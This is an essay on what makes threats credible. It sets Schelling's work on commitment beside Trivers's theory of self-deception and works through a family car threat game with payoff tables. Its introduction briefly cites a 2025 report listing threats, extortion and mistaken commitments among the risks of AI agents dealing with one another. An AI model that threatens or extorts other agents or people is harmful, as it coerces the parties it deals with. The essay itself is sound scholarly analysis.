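# Believing One's Own Threat: Self-Deception, Self-Modification and Real Commitment

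## What makes a threat believable, and how bluffing differs from being bound

A threat is a statement that one party will harm another unless the other does as it asks, where carrying out the threat would also hurt the party making it. Unions threaten strikes that would leave their own members without wages, governments threaten wars they would hate to fight, and parents threaten to cancel holidays they have already paid for. The other side therefore has an obvious reason to doubt that the threat will be carried out.

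One way to overcome that doubt is to be sincere. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threatener can gain by actually binding itself to carry out a threat, and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers explained why people might come to believe a falsehood before they tell it to others. These ideas differ because someone who sincerely believes he will carry out a threat may still fail to do so. The problem is no longer limited to humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI agents dealing with one another.

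### Threats, warnings and commitments

A mother is driving her two children to the beach. The boy keeps hitting his sister, and the mother says she will turn the car round and go home if he does it again. She is the threatener, and he is the counterpart, the party whose choice she wants to change.

The mother has looked forward to the beach all week and would hate to turn round, so her statement is a threat in the strict sense. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first edition 1960) reserves the word for saying one will do something that one would plainly rather not do when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, Schelling prefers to call that a warning, because the householder has every reason to call them. Slantchev (2014), in a set of lecture notes titled *National Security Strategy*, adds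 that a promise burdens its maker when it works, whereas a threat does so only when it fails, so the mother loses nothing if the boy behaves.

A commitment is a change that makes a party later carry out an act it would otherwise avoid. The change may remove the alternative, as when a driver approaches a crossing too fast to stop. It may give the decision to someone with different interests. Or it may make backing down worse than going ahead. Schelling mentions a person who arranges to look like a coward in public if he gives way.

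A threat is credible when the counterpart believes it strongly enough to change its behavior. A party can be committed to an action without being credible. Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, a review of Schelling's later work, imagines Fred, who promises to bring home a newspaper so that Jane, who is unwell, need not go out. Jane thinks he is absent-minded and goes out to buy one herself. Fred then brings the newspaper as promised, but his promise has not changed what Jane did. The standard example for threats is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Slantchev also uses. An atomic explosion on Soviet territory sets the device off automatically, so the Soviets are firmly committed, but they have not told the Americans that it exists.

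### The threat game

Once we put numbers on it, the mother's situation can represent many others. The counterpart moves first and either challenges the threat (the boy hits his sister) or does not. After a challenge, the threatener either concedes (the mother drives on) or punishes (she turns back).

| Outcome | Threatener gets | Counterpart gets |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 10 | 0 |
| Challenge, then concession | 4 | 6 |
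| Challenge, then punishment | 0 | −6 |

The numbers measure how much each party likes each outcome. Once the boy has hit his sister, the threat has failed to stop him. Driving on is now worth 4 to the mother and turning round is worth 0, so she drives on. The boy knows his mother and can predict this. He hits, because that gets him 6 and behaving gets him 0. The threat gains her nothing, since she would have had the same 4 if she had kept quiet.

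Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that when a threat is valuable only because it influences what someone else does, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to carry it out once the other person has acted. He adds that game theorists were slow to see this because they followed John von Neumann in reducing every game to a single, simultaneous choice of complete plans. This reduction hides the problem in the mother's case. Her plan "turn round if he hits her" and the boy's plan "behave" form a Nash equilibrium, the usual minimum standard for a stable prediction, because neither can gain by changing plans alone. He would drop from 0 to −6 by switching, and she gets 10 whatever she plans to do if hit, since he never hits her. The problem appears only when we consider what she would do if he actually hit her.

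If she is bound, so that she truly cannot drive on after a blow, the boy is choosing between −6 and 0, and he behaves. Losing an option has raised her payoff from 4 to 10, and she never has to turn the car round. Slantchev gets the same result in a crisis game, where a player who gives up the option to back down secures a payoff of 1, compared with an expected −0.2 if it keeps that option.

The binding need not be physical. Anything that lowers the value of driving on by more than 4 points makes her prefer to turn round. As Myerson notes, reputation can have this effect. If conceding today would spoil her dealings with both children for the rest of the summer, she may have an ordinary reason to punish. The game in the table leaves out such effects, since it is played once and has no later consequences.

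### How sure the counterpart has to be

Few counterparts are certain either way. Write *p* for the chance, as the counterpart judges it, that a challenge will meet with punishment. A challenge then brings 6 with probability 1 − *p* and −6 with probability *p*, so that on average it is worth

6(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 6 − 12*p*.

Holding back is worth 0, so challenging is better when 6 − 12*p* is above zero, or when *p* is below one half. At exactly one half the two options are worth the same, and we can safely assume that the counterpart holds back. So the threat deters if and only if the counterpart puts the chance of punishment at one half or more.

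Schelling derives a general formula for this threshold, 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the counterpart's loss if punished divided by its gain if the challenge goes unpunished. Here both are 6, so *X* is 1. If the boy stood to lose 54 instead of 6 from turning round, a one-in-ten chance of it would be enough to keep him quiet.

The threatener's own payoffs do not appear in this calculation. Schelling argued at length that a threat can be plausible even if it would hurt the person making it more than the victim. The common intuition is the opposite, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took roughly that view in their textbook *Games and Decisions*. But if someone threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast, and you know he has arranged to have no choice, he will get the toast. What the threatener stands to lose matters in practice because it is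 evidence about *p*. A boy who can see that his mother is desperate for a swim will put the chance of going home rather low.

Because the threshold is one half, the threatener also need not be certain to act. If a coin toss that nobody controlled determined whether the car turned round, the boy would behave. Saying "I might turn round" does not have the same effect because, as Schelling observes, people who say they may act are admitting that the decision is still theirs, and the boy already knows how she decides.

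### Why saying so is not enough

The mother cannot raise *p* above one half by adding that she really means it, because she would add this whether or not it was true. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that the listener cannot verify it, but they deny that it is always uninformative. In one of their examples, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant would be unhappy in the wrong one. She tells the firm how able she is, and the firm believes her because a lie would only get her the job she does not want.

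They propose two tests for statements about what the speaker is going to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to do what she said. The statement "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when it comes from a colleague who wants company at dinner.

The mother's threat is not self-signalling, because she wants the boy to believe her whether or not she is bluffing. If she is bluffing, she prefers 10 to 4, and if she is not, she prefers 10 to 0. Farrell and Rabin treat a statement as self-committing if it describes a Nash equilibrium. The threat does, but only because nobody tests a threat that everybody believes. If the boy lashes out anyway, his having believed her gives her no reason to prefer 0 to 4.

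Bluffs still work sometimes. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory implies. If a boy has found that six adults in ten mean what they say, he will put *p* at 0.6 and sit still. His mother then gets her 10 with words alone, because more truthful adults have led him to believe such threats.

### Believing the threat and carrying it out

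So far the mother has known whether she was bound. People don't always know this about themselves. A threatener's belief about whether it will carry out its threat can differ from its disposition, which is what it would do after a challenge, whatever it says or believes. There are four cases, since a threatener may or may not believe it will carry out the threat, and may or may not be disposed to do so.

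A bluffer neither believes the threat nor would carry it out. The mother has paid for the beach house, knows she will drive on, and makes her threat with as straight a face as she can. Bluffing is also called feigned commitment, which means claiming to be committed while knowing that you are not.

In a self-deceived threat, the threatener believes the threat but would not carry it out. The mother is furious and means it when she says she will turn the car around if the boy hits his sister. When he does, she looks at the clock and the traffic going the other way and drives on. She was wrong about what she would do, but she didn't lie. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that states bluff, but that they also make threats sincerely and then change their minds (passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, 2026). "Self-deceived" may be too harsh a word for some of these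 cases, since it also covers honest mistakes about one's own future conduct.

In a known commitment, the threatener believes the threat and would carry it out. For example, the mother is letting the children's grandfather drive, and he never wanted to go to the beach and will take the first excuse to go home. The commitment is "known" because the threatener knows about it, whether or not the boy does. An older example, which Fileva repeats from Schelling, is the Greek army under Xenophon. With the Persians in pursuit and an impassable ravine behind it, the army had nowhere to go and would obviously fight if attacked.

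The remaining case is the unwitting commitment, in which the threatener would carry out the threat but does not believe that it would. The mother thinks she is bluffing, as she has on many other drives. The boy hits his sister, and to her own surprise the mother turns the car round. This may be the most wasteful of the four cases. She had a disposition that would have deterred him, but she talked like someone who did not mean it, so he concluded that she was bluffing, and both ended up with the worst outcome available.

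| Case | Believes its threat? | Would carry it out? | Payoffs after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | No | No | 4, 6 |
| Self-deceived threat | Yes | No | 4, 6 |
| Known commitment | Yes | Yes | 0, −6 |
| Unwitting commitment | No | Yes | 0, −6 |

The two cases in which belief and disposition disagree are probably not rare. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that when negotiators stake their position on public opinion or on their members' anger, neither side, not even the one that made the commitment, is entirely clear how strong it is.

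What happens after a challenge depends only on disposition, as the last column shows. If the boy could see his mother's disposition directly, her beliefs would not matter to him. He cannot, so he has to guess from her voice, her face and what she did last time. If sincerity shows, and raises his estimate of the chance that she would carry out the threat from below one half to above it, then a self-deceived threat yields the full 10, as a real commitment would. Nobody would discover the difference, because a threat that works is never tested, and the mother could remain convinced that she would have turned the car round.

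A bluffer might therefore try to believe her own threat. Suppose the mother, on the motorway, talks herself into believing that she will turn round at the next blow. She is no longer bluffing, but has she also changed what she would do when the blow comes, and so become committed, or has she only deceived herself?

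## Schelling on making a false claim true

Schelling wrote that people can gain by limiting or sabotaging themselves, but most of the people who do so in the opening chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* believe nothing false. They look dangerous, place a bet, send an agent or swear an oath, and only one of them relies on simply feeling resolved. A mother who talks herself into believing her own threat is therefore unlike most of Schelling's examples, though she might seem to be following his advice. The blog post *Why we Deceive Ourselves* (2019), for example, describes a school of thought that sees self-deception as a way of manipulating other people, and traces it to his work on self-limitation and self-sabotage.

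### The man on the porch

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) objected to the idea that bargaining power belongs to the strong, the clever and the skilled. He wrote that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. In his example, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

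The man's eyes matter because they are evidence of his disposition, and even weak evidence can be enough. If the householder would pay $1,000 to avoid a stabbing on his porch, it is worth handing over $10 once the chance of a stabbing reaches one in a hundred. A wild-looking man may seem that likely to use the knife when a calm man with clear eyes would not. The man's beliefs about himself hardly matter. He may be certain that he will use the knife, or he may not have thought about what he will do after knocking. He needs a householder who can see him, who takes his appearance as a sign of what he would do, and who would mind if he did it.

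Schelling suggests that a calmer person might imitate him in one of two ways. He could pretend to underestimate how much carrying out his threat would hurt him, so that others would expect him to carry it out by mistake. Or he could pretend to want revenge so badly that the harm to himself would not stop him. This second pretence probably comes most easily to people who really are vengeful, an idea that leads towards Schelling's later papers on involuntary commitment. Schelling concludes that anyone else must find a way to commit himself.

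Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, borrows a similar character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with nitroglycerin walks safely past the London police because he carries some in his jacket and keeps one hand on the detonator. He explains that he is safe because the police believe he would use it, and that the explosive alone would not protect him. Schelling says we may call him a fanatic, a faker or a shrewd diplomatist, but the police cannot tell which he is and leave him alone either way. Schelling does not want the American government to copy him, though. He writes that becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats, and that people without that character have to use brains and skill instead.

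### The buyer who bets against himself

Schelling argues that how one person can make another believe something depends a good deal on whether it is true. A healthy man can have a reputable doctor vouch for his health, and a firm can open its audited books. Someone making a false claim has no such evidence, so he may do best to make the claim true.

The buyer wants a house near his business. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. He could make this true by moving his business away, which would lower the house's value to him, but then he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does.

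The buyer is in effect threatening to walk away from a house he wants. The table shows his gain from buying at different prices, with walking away counted as zero. The $3,000 bet is an addition to Schelling's example.

| Price | Gain with no bet | Gain with a $5,000 bet | Gain with a $3,000 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $16,500 | $3,500 | −$1,500 | $500 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |
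| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | −$2,000 |

Without a bet, the buyer gains at any price below $20,000, and a seller who knows this can ignore his claim that he won't pay more than $16,000. With $5,000 at stake, he loses at every price above $16,000, so he really would rather walk away. A $3,000 bet is too small because he would still gain at any price below $17,000. The bet has to be at least $4,000, the difference between what the house is worth to him and the most he says he will pay.

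Once he has made the bet, the buyer can show the seller the contract, so he does not have to pretend or work himself into a mood. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, a history of Schelling's thinking, sees the example as a shift from asking whether a claim is true to the power of commitment to make it true. Fontaine also calls this a "make-believe strategy", an odd name, since the seller ends up with an accurate belief about the buyer.

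The bet works only if the seller learns of it, understands it and expects a court to enforce it. He also has to prefer $16,000 to no sale, and not be so angry that he keeps the house out of spite.

The buyer must also be unable to undo the bet. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell the house for $16,000. The third party would gain by agreeing, since he collects no forfeit if the house sells for $16,000, and even $100 is better than nothing. Once released, the buyer would again pay up to $20,000. The strength of the bet therefore depends on whether anyone can undo it before it takes effect. It is safer if the third party is expensive to reach, or if the buyer has bet with so many people that the seller cannot afford to bring them all in. In a footnote on a similar contract, Schelling imagines institutions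 whose business is holding such contracts and which depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them. He finds it remarkable that no simple, universal way of committing oneself exists.

### The agent who cannot give way

The buyer can also get his price by sending someone else. Suppose a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, and the agent cannot exceed his authority. If the seller knows all this, he can only sell at $16,000 or keep the house, even if the agent privately thinks it would be a bargain at $19,000.

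This goes against the common advice, which Schelling says negotiators themselves are fond of giving, to choose good negotiators and then give them complete flexibility. Fontaine opens with an exchange from the writer Francis Walder, in which Charles IX of France forbids his negotiator to retreat a single step. The negotiator replies that he is a diplomat and that the king should find a soldier. If Schelling is right, the king's order strengthened the negotiator's bargaining position, provided that the other side heard about it.

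Schelling came to these ideas more through foreign aid than through nuclear strategy. Fontaine recounts that Schelling joined the Marshall Plan in 1948 and later reviewed aid proposals for the White House. In one of Schelling's examples, American officials are negotiating over aid or tariffs. If they are free to make the best deal they can, their partners may expect them to concede rather than break off the talks, and so they concede. They can hold firm if a law fixes their position and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it.

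An agent may also have different motives from the person who sends him, as with the grandfather who is driving and never wanted to go to the beach. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Schelling adds that a rational player may benefit from choosing irrational agents, such as the thugs and sadists whom people use to collect extortion money or guard prisoners. In all these cases, the other side has to know who is now making the decision and must be unable to appeal to the person who used to make it.

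### Wishing to be less than rational

Picking an irrational agent is one application of Schelling's broader claim that it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself "not altogether rational", or at least to wish for the power to suspend some rational abilities temporarily. This sounds more like a case for deluding oneself than anything else in the book.

But Schelling uses the word "rationality" very broadly, to mean a collection of attributes that includes having consistent values, calculating correctly, communicating efficiently and being able to receive messages. Some of these attributes are outside a person's head, such as their hearing aid, the reliability of the mail, the legal system, and the rationality of their agents and partners.

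Someone who fears extortion could therefore defend himself by drugging his brain, a suggestion that the philosopher Derek Parfit later developed into an example about an armed robber. Schelling says that isolating himself somewhere remote, getting the law to impound his assets, or breaking the hand he signs checks with would work equally well. With a broken hand, he thinks as clearly as ever, and both he and the extortionist know that he cannot sign. Only the drug interferes with his mind, and even the drug does not have to give him a false belief.

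Institutions can also help people by limiting what they can do. The secret ballot leaves a voter unable to prove how he voted, so nobody gains by threatening him over his vote. Schelling also mentions that England once made it a grave offence to pay off coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, though the law seems hard on the victims.

Most of these are ways of resisting threats, and they work only if the threatener notices them in time. Schelling says it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives if the other side has already committed itself to the threat. In *The Art of Commitment* he recalls the trouble British and American diplomats had explaining to Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's leader in the early 1950s, what his obstinacy over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company would do to his country. Mossadegh wore pajamas and reportedly wept, and it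 was apparently unclear whether he understood them. Even if he understood perfectly well, their doubt was enough to blunt the threat.

### The buyer who feels resolved

Private conviction matters more in a puzzle that Schelling sets just before he introduces the bet. A buyer and a seller know everything about each other, so the seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000. The buyer says that he is nevertheless firmly resolved, as a tactic, not to go above $16,000, and the seller gives in. Schelling asks whether the buyer fooled the seller.

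The buyer did not lie about a fact, such as his income or the size of his family. He may have convinced the seller of the truth, or he may not have known himself what he would do if the tactic failed. Schelling considers a buyer who "feels" firmly resolved because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller does give in, the buyer may say afterwards that he was not fooling. Schelling does not decide whether he was, and says only that the notions of bluffing and fooling do not adequately describe what happened.

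Feeling resolved has not changed the buyer's incentives. If the seller refuses and asks for $18,000, the buyer can still gain $2,000 by paying. He was also resolved only because he expected the seller to give in, and he has just learned that he was wrong. He may still walk away out of pride, but if he pays, his threat was self-deceived.

The buyer's certainty is circular, since he is sure because he expects the seller to yield, and the seller yields because the buyer is sure. A seller who feels certain that the buyer will come up to $19,000 has equally good grounds. Schelling had already observed that in pure bargaining each side's expectations depend on the other's, and that no price within the range both would accept gives them a reason to settle there.

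So this buyer needs more from the seller than the man with the bet does. The seller has to notice the buyer's feeling, believe it predicts what the buyer will do if refused, and have no equally strong feeling of his own. He also has to be fairly sure that the buyer will walk away. Suppose the house is worth $15,000 to the seller, who can either accept $16,000 or hold out for $19,000. Accepting gains him $1,000. Holding out gains him $4,000 if the buyer pays and nothing if the buyer walks away. He should accept only if he thinks the buyer is at least 75% likely to walk away, whereas 1% was enough for the man on the porch. A bet that the seller can inspect should make him that sure, but a determined expression probably won't.

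### The people who cross their hearts

Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Bargaining there becomes a race. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets his price, unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". (When they bargain by letter, the oaths may cross in the post.)

Next he supposes that only some people belong to the cult in which the words are binding, or are believed to be, and that everyone knows who the members are. Only members can then commit themselves. If a member offers $16,000 to an outsider who is asking $19,000, the offer is final but the asking price can still change. Schelling describes the outsider as "asserting his reservation price", the limit beyond which he would rather not deal, whereas the member creates his by committing to it.

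The words about belief matter because a member's belief in the oath lets it work with no penalty behind it. Suppose a member has sworn not to pay more than $16,000 and believes that he cannot break an oath. If the seller asks for $18,000, he will walk away, even though buying would gain him $2,000. His belief has changed his disposition. Because the belief is about the oath rather than the seller, the seller's refusal gives him no reason to abandon it. The buyer who merely felt resolved lost the basis for his resolve when the seller refused. The member also has an advantage over the man with the bet, because there is no third party for the seller to pay off.

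The member's oath works only if the seller knows he is a member, believes that members keep their oaths, and has not sworn an oath first. Under these conditions, a member who has privately lost his faith can also swear and get his price. He is bluffing, and the bluff works because other members are sincere. Outsiders would like to do the same, which is presumably why Schelling makes membership public knowledge.

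### Does Schelling recommend believing one's own threats?

The best evidence that Schelling does is in *The Art of Commitment*, where he writes that persuading others that one would fight abroad requires having that intention, "even deliberately acquiring" it. He also says that the United States gives up options to adopt its intentions, not merely to display them.

But Schelling recommends giving up the other options. A soldier who has burned the bridge behind him intends to fight because he can do nothing else. Schelling argues that the American government cannot just say it will react, because the Soviets would expect it to think again and allow them what his children call "one more chance". The government has to get into a position where it cannot help reacting, or where not reacting would do it overwhelming harm.

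In his address of October 22, 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere would require full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling considers such a response irrational, but says that for all he knows Kennedy meant it. He thinks that even if the declaration was pure rhetoric, it made nuclear war after a single explosion somewhat more likely, because people would have taken it as policy. On this account, the speech could change what the government would do even if Kennedy didn't believe it.

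Others who explain how to make threats credible also focus on incentives. Slantchev lists three methods: reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs and manipulating risk. Myerson finds Schelling's answer in reputation, and illustrates it with two games played in a row. Each player can gain 20 by cheating in the first game, but would then lose 30 in the second because the other would treat him badly. This keeps both players from cheating, even if neither is sincere.

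Fileva raises the idea that making a commitment requires a change of heart. She imagines Pete, who stays true to Laura all his life even though Laura never believed he would and left him. Fileva thinks Pete succeeded in an important sense, but by Schelling's standard he failed, as Fred did with his newspaper.

The popular reading therefore fits the buyer who feels resolved and, less closely, the believing members of the cult. Schelling recommends neither as a model. He uses the resolved buyer to show that "bluffing" is too crude a word, and the oath to illustrate a world in which commitment is easy. He also does not explain how the seller could tell a buyer who feels resolved from one who is pretending.

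## Trivers on hiding the truth from oneself to hide it from others

Robert Trivers offers a reason why a seller can sometimes tell a buyer who feels resolved from one who is only pretending. Pretending takes effort that others can notice. Someone who no longer knows he is pretending doesn't have to make that effort, so he should be harder to catch. Trivers believes natural selection has favored self-deception mainly because of this advantage. He wrote about deceit in general and said little about threats, so we have to apply most of his argument to them ourselves.

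### From a foreword to a theory

Trivers first published the idea in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He reasoned that if deceit is fundamental to animal communication, selection must favor animals that can spot it. That should in turn favor a degree of self-deception, which keeps some facts and motives unconscious so that "the subtle signs of self-knowledge" do not give the deceiver away.

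In *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2011), Trivers recalls that he had the idea in 1972, while thinking about conflicts between parents and their offspring. He was puzzled that our senses give us a detailed and accurate picture of the world and our minds then distort it, which seemed wasteful. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), he writes that a solitary animal would have almost nothing to gain by misinforming itself, so he looks for the benefit of self-deception in dealings with others.

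A simple drawing in Trivers's 2000 paper shows an eye looking at a mind that holds a true and a false version of the same fact. The false version is in the conscious part, which the onlooker sees first, and the true version is in the unconscious part.

Dividing the mind this way also lets Trivers avoid an old paradox. If deceiving people means getting them to believe what you know to be false, self-deceivers must know and not know the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who think self-deception is typically intentional avoid the paradox by introducing divisions of some kind, while others deny that it is typically intentional. Trivers identifies the self with the conscious mind, and the rest of the mind hides the truth from it. He thinks this usually happens unconsciously, so nobody has to plan it.

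In the 2000 paper, Trivers lists five situations in which he expects self-deception to flourish. The closest to a threat is a false account of one's own intentions. For example, he sometimes wants to go to a place, C, but cannot justify the time and expense. He leaps at a chance to go to B, which is near C, and thinks of C only when he gets to B. Until then, he would have sincerely denied planning to visit C. Someone making a threat could be just as wrong about what she intends to do.

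Trivers also says he is an unconscious petty thief. He pockets pens and lighters while talking to their owners, and once took a Jamaican school principal's keys. If anyone challenges him, he can be sincerely surprised. But the habit seems to be poorly monitored, since he also pockets the chalk he is lecturing with and then has none left.

Trivers set out a fuller version with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that self-deception evolved to help people avoid the cues that come with conscious deception. They claim that it also removes the mental effort of lying and can reduce the punishment if the deception is discovered, presumably because people are more forgiving of someone who did not know.

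Both advantages apply to the mother driving to the beach, though the second is worth less to her than to an ordinary liar. If she believes that she will turn the car round, she doesn't have to be careful not to mention lunch on the sand. If her son hits his sister and she drives on, she can truthfully say that she meant the threat when she made it. That may clear her of lying, but her son has still learned that she does not turn round, and on the next drive that will matter more to him than whether she was sincere.

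### What gives a liar away

A tell is an involuntary sign that a speaker does not believe what she says. Trivers traces tells to three sources. Liars may be nervous because they fear being caught or feel guilty. They may also control themselves too much while trying not to look nervous. Finally, lying takes mental effort, which psychologists call cognitive load, because a liar has to suppress the truth, invent something plausible that the listener can't contradict, say it convincingly and remember it afterwards.

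People blink and fidget more when they are nervous, but less under cognitive load. Trivers reports that liars tend to blink less, often fidget less and often pause for longer, and that men use fewer hand gestures when lying. He concludes that load usually matters most, control a little, and nervousness hardly at all. Nervousness is a poor guide partly because honest people also become nervous when someone suspects them, and partly because practiced liars have learned to hide it.

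Trivers gives an example from his property in Jamaica, where he questioned a young man who had arrived on a motorcycle. Trivers believed the man had come to rob him or extort money. The man said his name was Steve, but he paused when asked for his last name. Trivers remarked that this was not supposed to take long, and the man, whose real name was Omar Clarke, said "Jones".

A liar's attempts to control her behavior produce their own tells. Tensing the body raises the pitch of the voice, especially as she gets close to the key word, and trying to suppress the rise may push the pitch higher. A liar who keeps the truth out of her conscious mind avoids this problem, since she has nothing to suppress and no second story to keep track of.

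How much she gains depends on how visible the signs of lying were. Later research has found the nonverbal signs faint and unreliable, and most people are mediocre at reading them. Liars' voices are higher-pitched on average, for example, but this is hard to detect in a stranger whose normal voice you have never heard, and easier for a boy who has listened to his mother for eight years.

A bluffed threat may also be an unusually easy lie to tell. "I'll turn this car round" is short and about the future, so the boy has no facts to check and his mother has no story to remember. Trivers notes that well-rehearsed lies come out quickly, and most parents have had practice with this one. The source of tells that he considers most important ought therefore to be weak here, at least until the boy asks something like what will happen to the money for the beach house, and a bluffer has to make up an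 answer.

### Two animals before a fight

Trivers comes closest to discussing threats when he describes two animals squaring off. Each judges its opponent's self-confidence as well as its own, because confidence helps predict who will win. An animal can puff itself up to look bigger, but this is fairly obvious to an observer. Faking confidence is easier, and therefore worth doing well. Trivers suggests that animals that believe in their own exaggerated strength are "probably" more likely to make an opponent back down than animals that know they are posing, but he offers no experiment to show this.

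In the 2000 paper he had added that animals also attend to each other's level of motivation, and that selective forgetting could boost both. An animal that has forgotten its last three defeats will approach the next fight with some confidence.

Trivers thinks the exaggeration has to stay within plausible limits. As evidence he cites a study in which people looked at photographs of their own faces that a computer had made up to 50% less or 50% more attractive. They chose the version that was 20% more attractive as the one they most resembled. A threatener presumably faces a similar limit. The mother may come to believe she would turn round, but she would have trouble believing she would sell the car.

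A threatener's strength determines what would happen in a fight, but whether there is a fight depends on its motivation. The boy knows that his mother can turn round and doubts only that she will. Yet beliefs about strength can affect motivation, because an animal that overrates its strength has a reason to attack that it would lack if it judged accurately. This false belief can make it carry out the threat, which is why Trivers blames overconfidence for wars.

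### Bluffers who deceive themselves in the threat game

The threat game shows how much a bluffer gains from self-deception, and what happens as self-deception becomes more common. In the game, the boy holds back if he thinks the chance of punishment is at least one half.

Suppose that 1,000 mothers make the threat. Of these, 450 believe what they say and would turn round. The other 550 are bluffing and know it. Bluffers show a tell 40% of the time, while sincere mothers show one 10% of the time because driving with two fighting children is a strain. These figures are invented, though 40% is not absurd. Trivers reports that Americans in interviews think other people detect 20% of their lies and may detect another 20%.

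| | Show a tell | Show no tell |
|---|---|---|
| Would turn round (450) | 45 | 405 |
| Bluffing (550) | 220 | 330 |
| Share who would turn round | 17% | 55% |

A boy who could not read tells would put the chance of punishment at 45% and hit his sister. If he can read them, he will still hit her when he notices a tell, because only 45 of the 265 mothers who show one would turn round. If he sees no tell, he puts the chance of punishment at 405 out of 735, or about 55%, and does not hit her.

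A bluffer therefore gets 10 when she keeps a straight face and 4 when she does not, for an average of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

Now suppose that one bluffer comes to believe her own threat. She would still drive on if hit, but she now shows a tell only as often as a sincere mother does. One mother in 1,000 makes no real difference to the boy's estimate, so her average rises to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

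The self-deceived mother even does slightly better than the mothers who really would turn round, who average 9. Both kinds occasionally look shifty for no good reason and get challenged, and when this happens the committed mother goes home while the self-deceived one still gets to the beach.

Other bluffers have the same reason to deceive themselves. If 250 of them do, 225 of those show no tell, and neither do 180 of the other 300 bluffers. There are then 405 calm mothers who would drive on and 405 who would turn round, so a boy who sees a calm face puts the chance that his mother will turn round at one half. If more than about 45% of bluffers deceive themselves, and boys learn this from experience, a calm face no longer persuades anyone and every boy hits his sister.

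| Average payoff to | Few bluffers deceive themselves | More than about 45% do |
|---|---|---|
| A bluffer | 7.6 | 4 |
| A self-deceived threatener | 9.4 | 4 |
| A committed threatener | 9 | 0 |

The committed mothers lose most, although they have done nothing different, because the sincerity they relied on no longer distinguishes them from bluffers. To be believed again, they would need evidence that a self-deceived mother could not produce, such as a grandfather at the wheel or a contract like the house buyer's.

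Nothing in the game keeps the number of bluffers from rising past 250, because each gains by deceiving herself as long as the trick works. If self-deception has some disadvantage of its own, those who practice it lose out once it stops working, and their number might then hover around 250. This resembles the contest Trivers describes in nature. A new deception is rare at first, and its victims have no defense against it. As it spreads, selection favors victims that can resist it, until a newer trick gets past them.

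The result depends on how many mothers would turn round. If fewer than 40% would, a calm face does not persuade the boy even when nobody is self-deceived. If more than half would, it persuades him however many are self-deceived. The result also requires bluffers to show a tell fairly often. If they did so only 20% of the time, 440 bluffers would look calm, compared with 405 committed mothers, and the boy would hit whether or not the mother looked calm. A bluffer would then gain nothing by believing her own threat. So if tells are as faint as later research suggests, self-deception may help in fewer situations than Trivers supposes.

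### When someone tests the threat

The example assumes that a self-deceived mother would drive on, and Trivers' theory gives some reason to expect this. He writes that it must usually be an advantage for the truth "to be registered somewhere", so he expects self-deception to exist alongside a more accurate view of the world.

Trivers's main evidence that people retain the truth they hide from themselves is an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim. People listened to recordings and tried to pick out their own voices while a device measured the electrical response of their skin, which jumps more at one's own voice than at someone else's. Some people failed to acknowledge their own voice although their skin had responded to it, and others claimed a stranger's voice as their own although their skin had not responded that way.

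Another result is awkward for Trivers, because the people who denied their own voices had the strongest skin responses to all the recordings. Skin conducts electricity better when it sweats, and Trivers says in the same paper that a listener could not catch him by his sweating palms if he were unaware of his own lie. If denial keeps the body tense, self-deceivers may still show signs that a listener could notice. But the experiment did not measure whether the deniers convinced anyone, and they may just have been more anxious people.

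Trivers also doubts that the conscious mind makes many decisions. He cites findings that the brain activity leading to an act begins about 350 milliseconds before the person consciously intends it, and says the conscious mind seems more of an onlooker than a decision-maker. If so, the mother's conviction is in the part of her mind that has least to do with turning the wheel. Findings about fractions of a second may have little bearing on a choice she can think over for several miles, but they make it harder to use Trivers' theory to show that sincerity binds anyone.

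On this account, believing her threat makes the mother a better bluffer without committing her. She has hidden from herself how much she wants to go to the beach, but she still wants to go. Some commentators on the 2011 article proposed that the hidden truth resurfaces once the deception has achieved its goal, so that the self-deceiver can use it again. This would suit a man selling a lame horse, who needs to believe the horse is sound only until the buyer has paid. With a threat, the truth becomes most useful just after someone challenges it, when a committed person would have to carry out the threat anyway.

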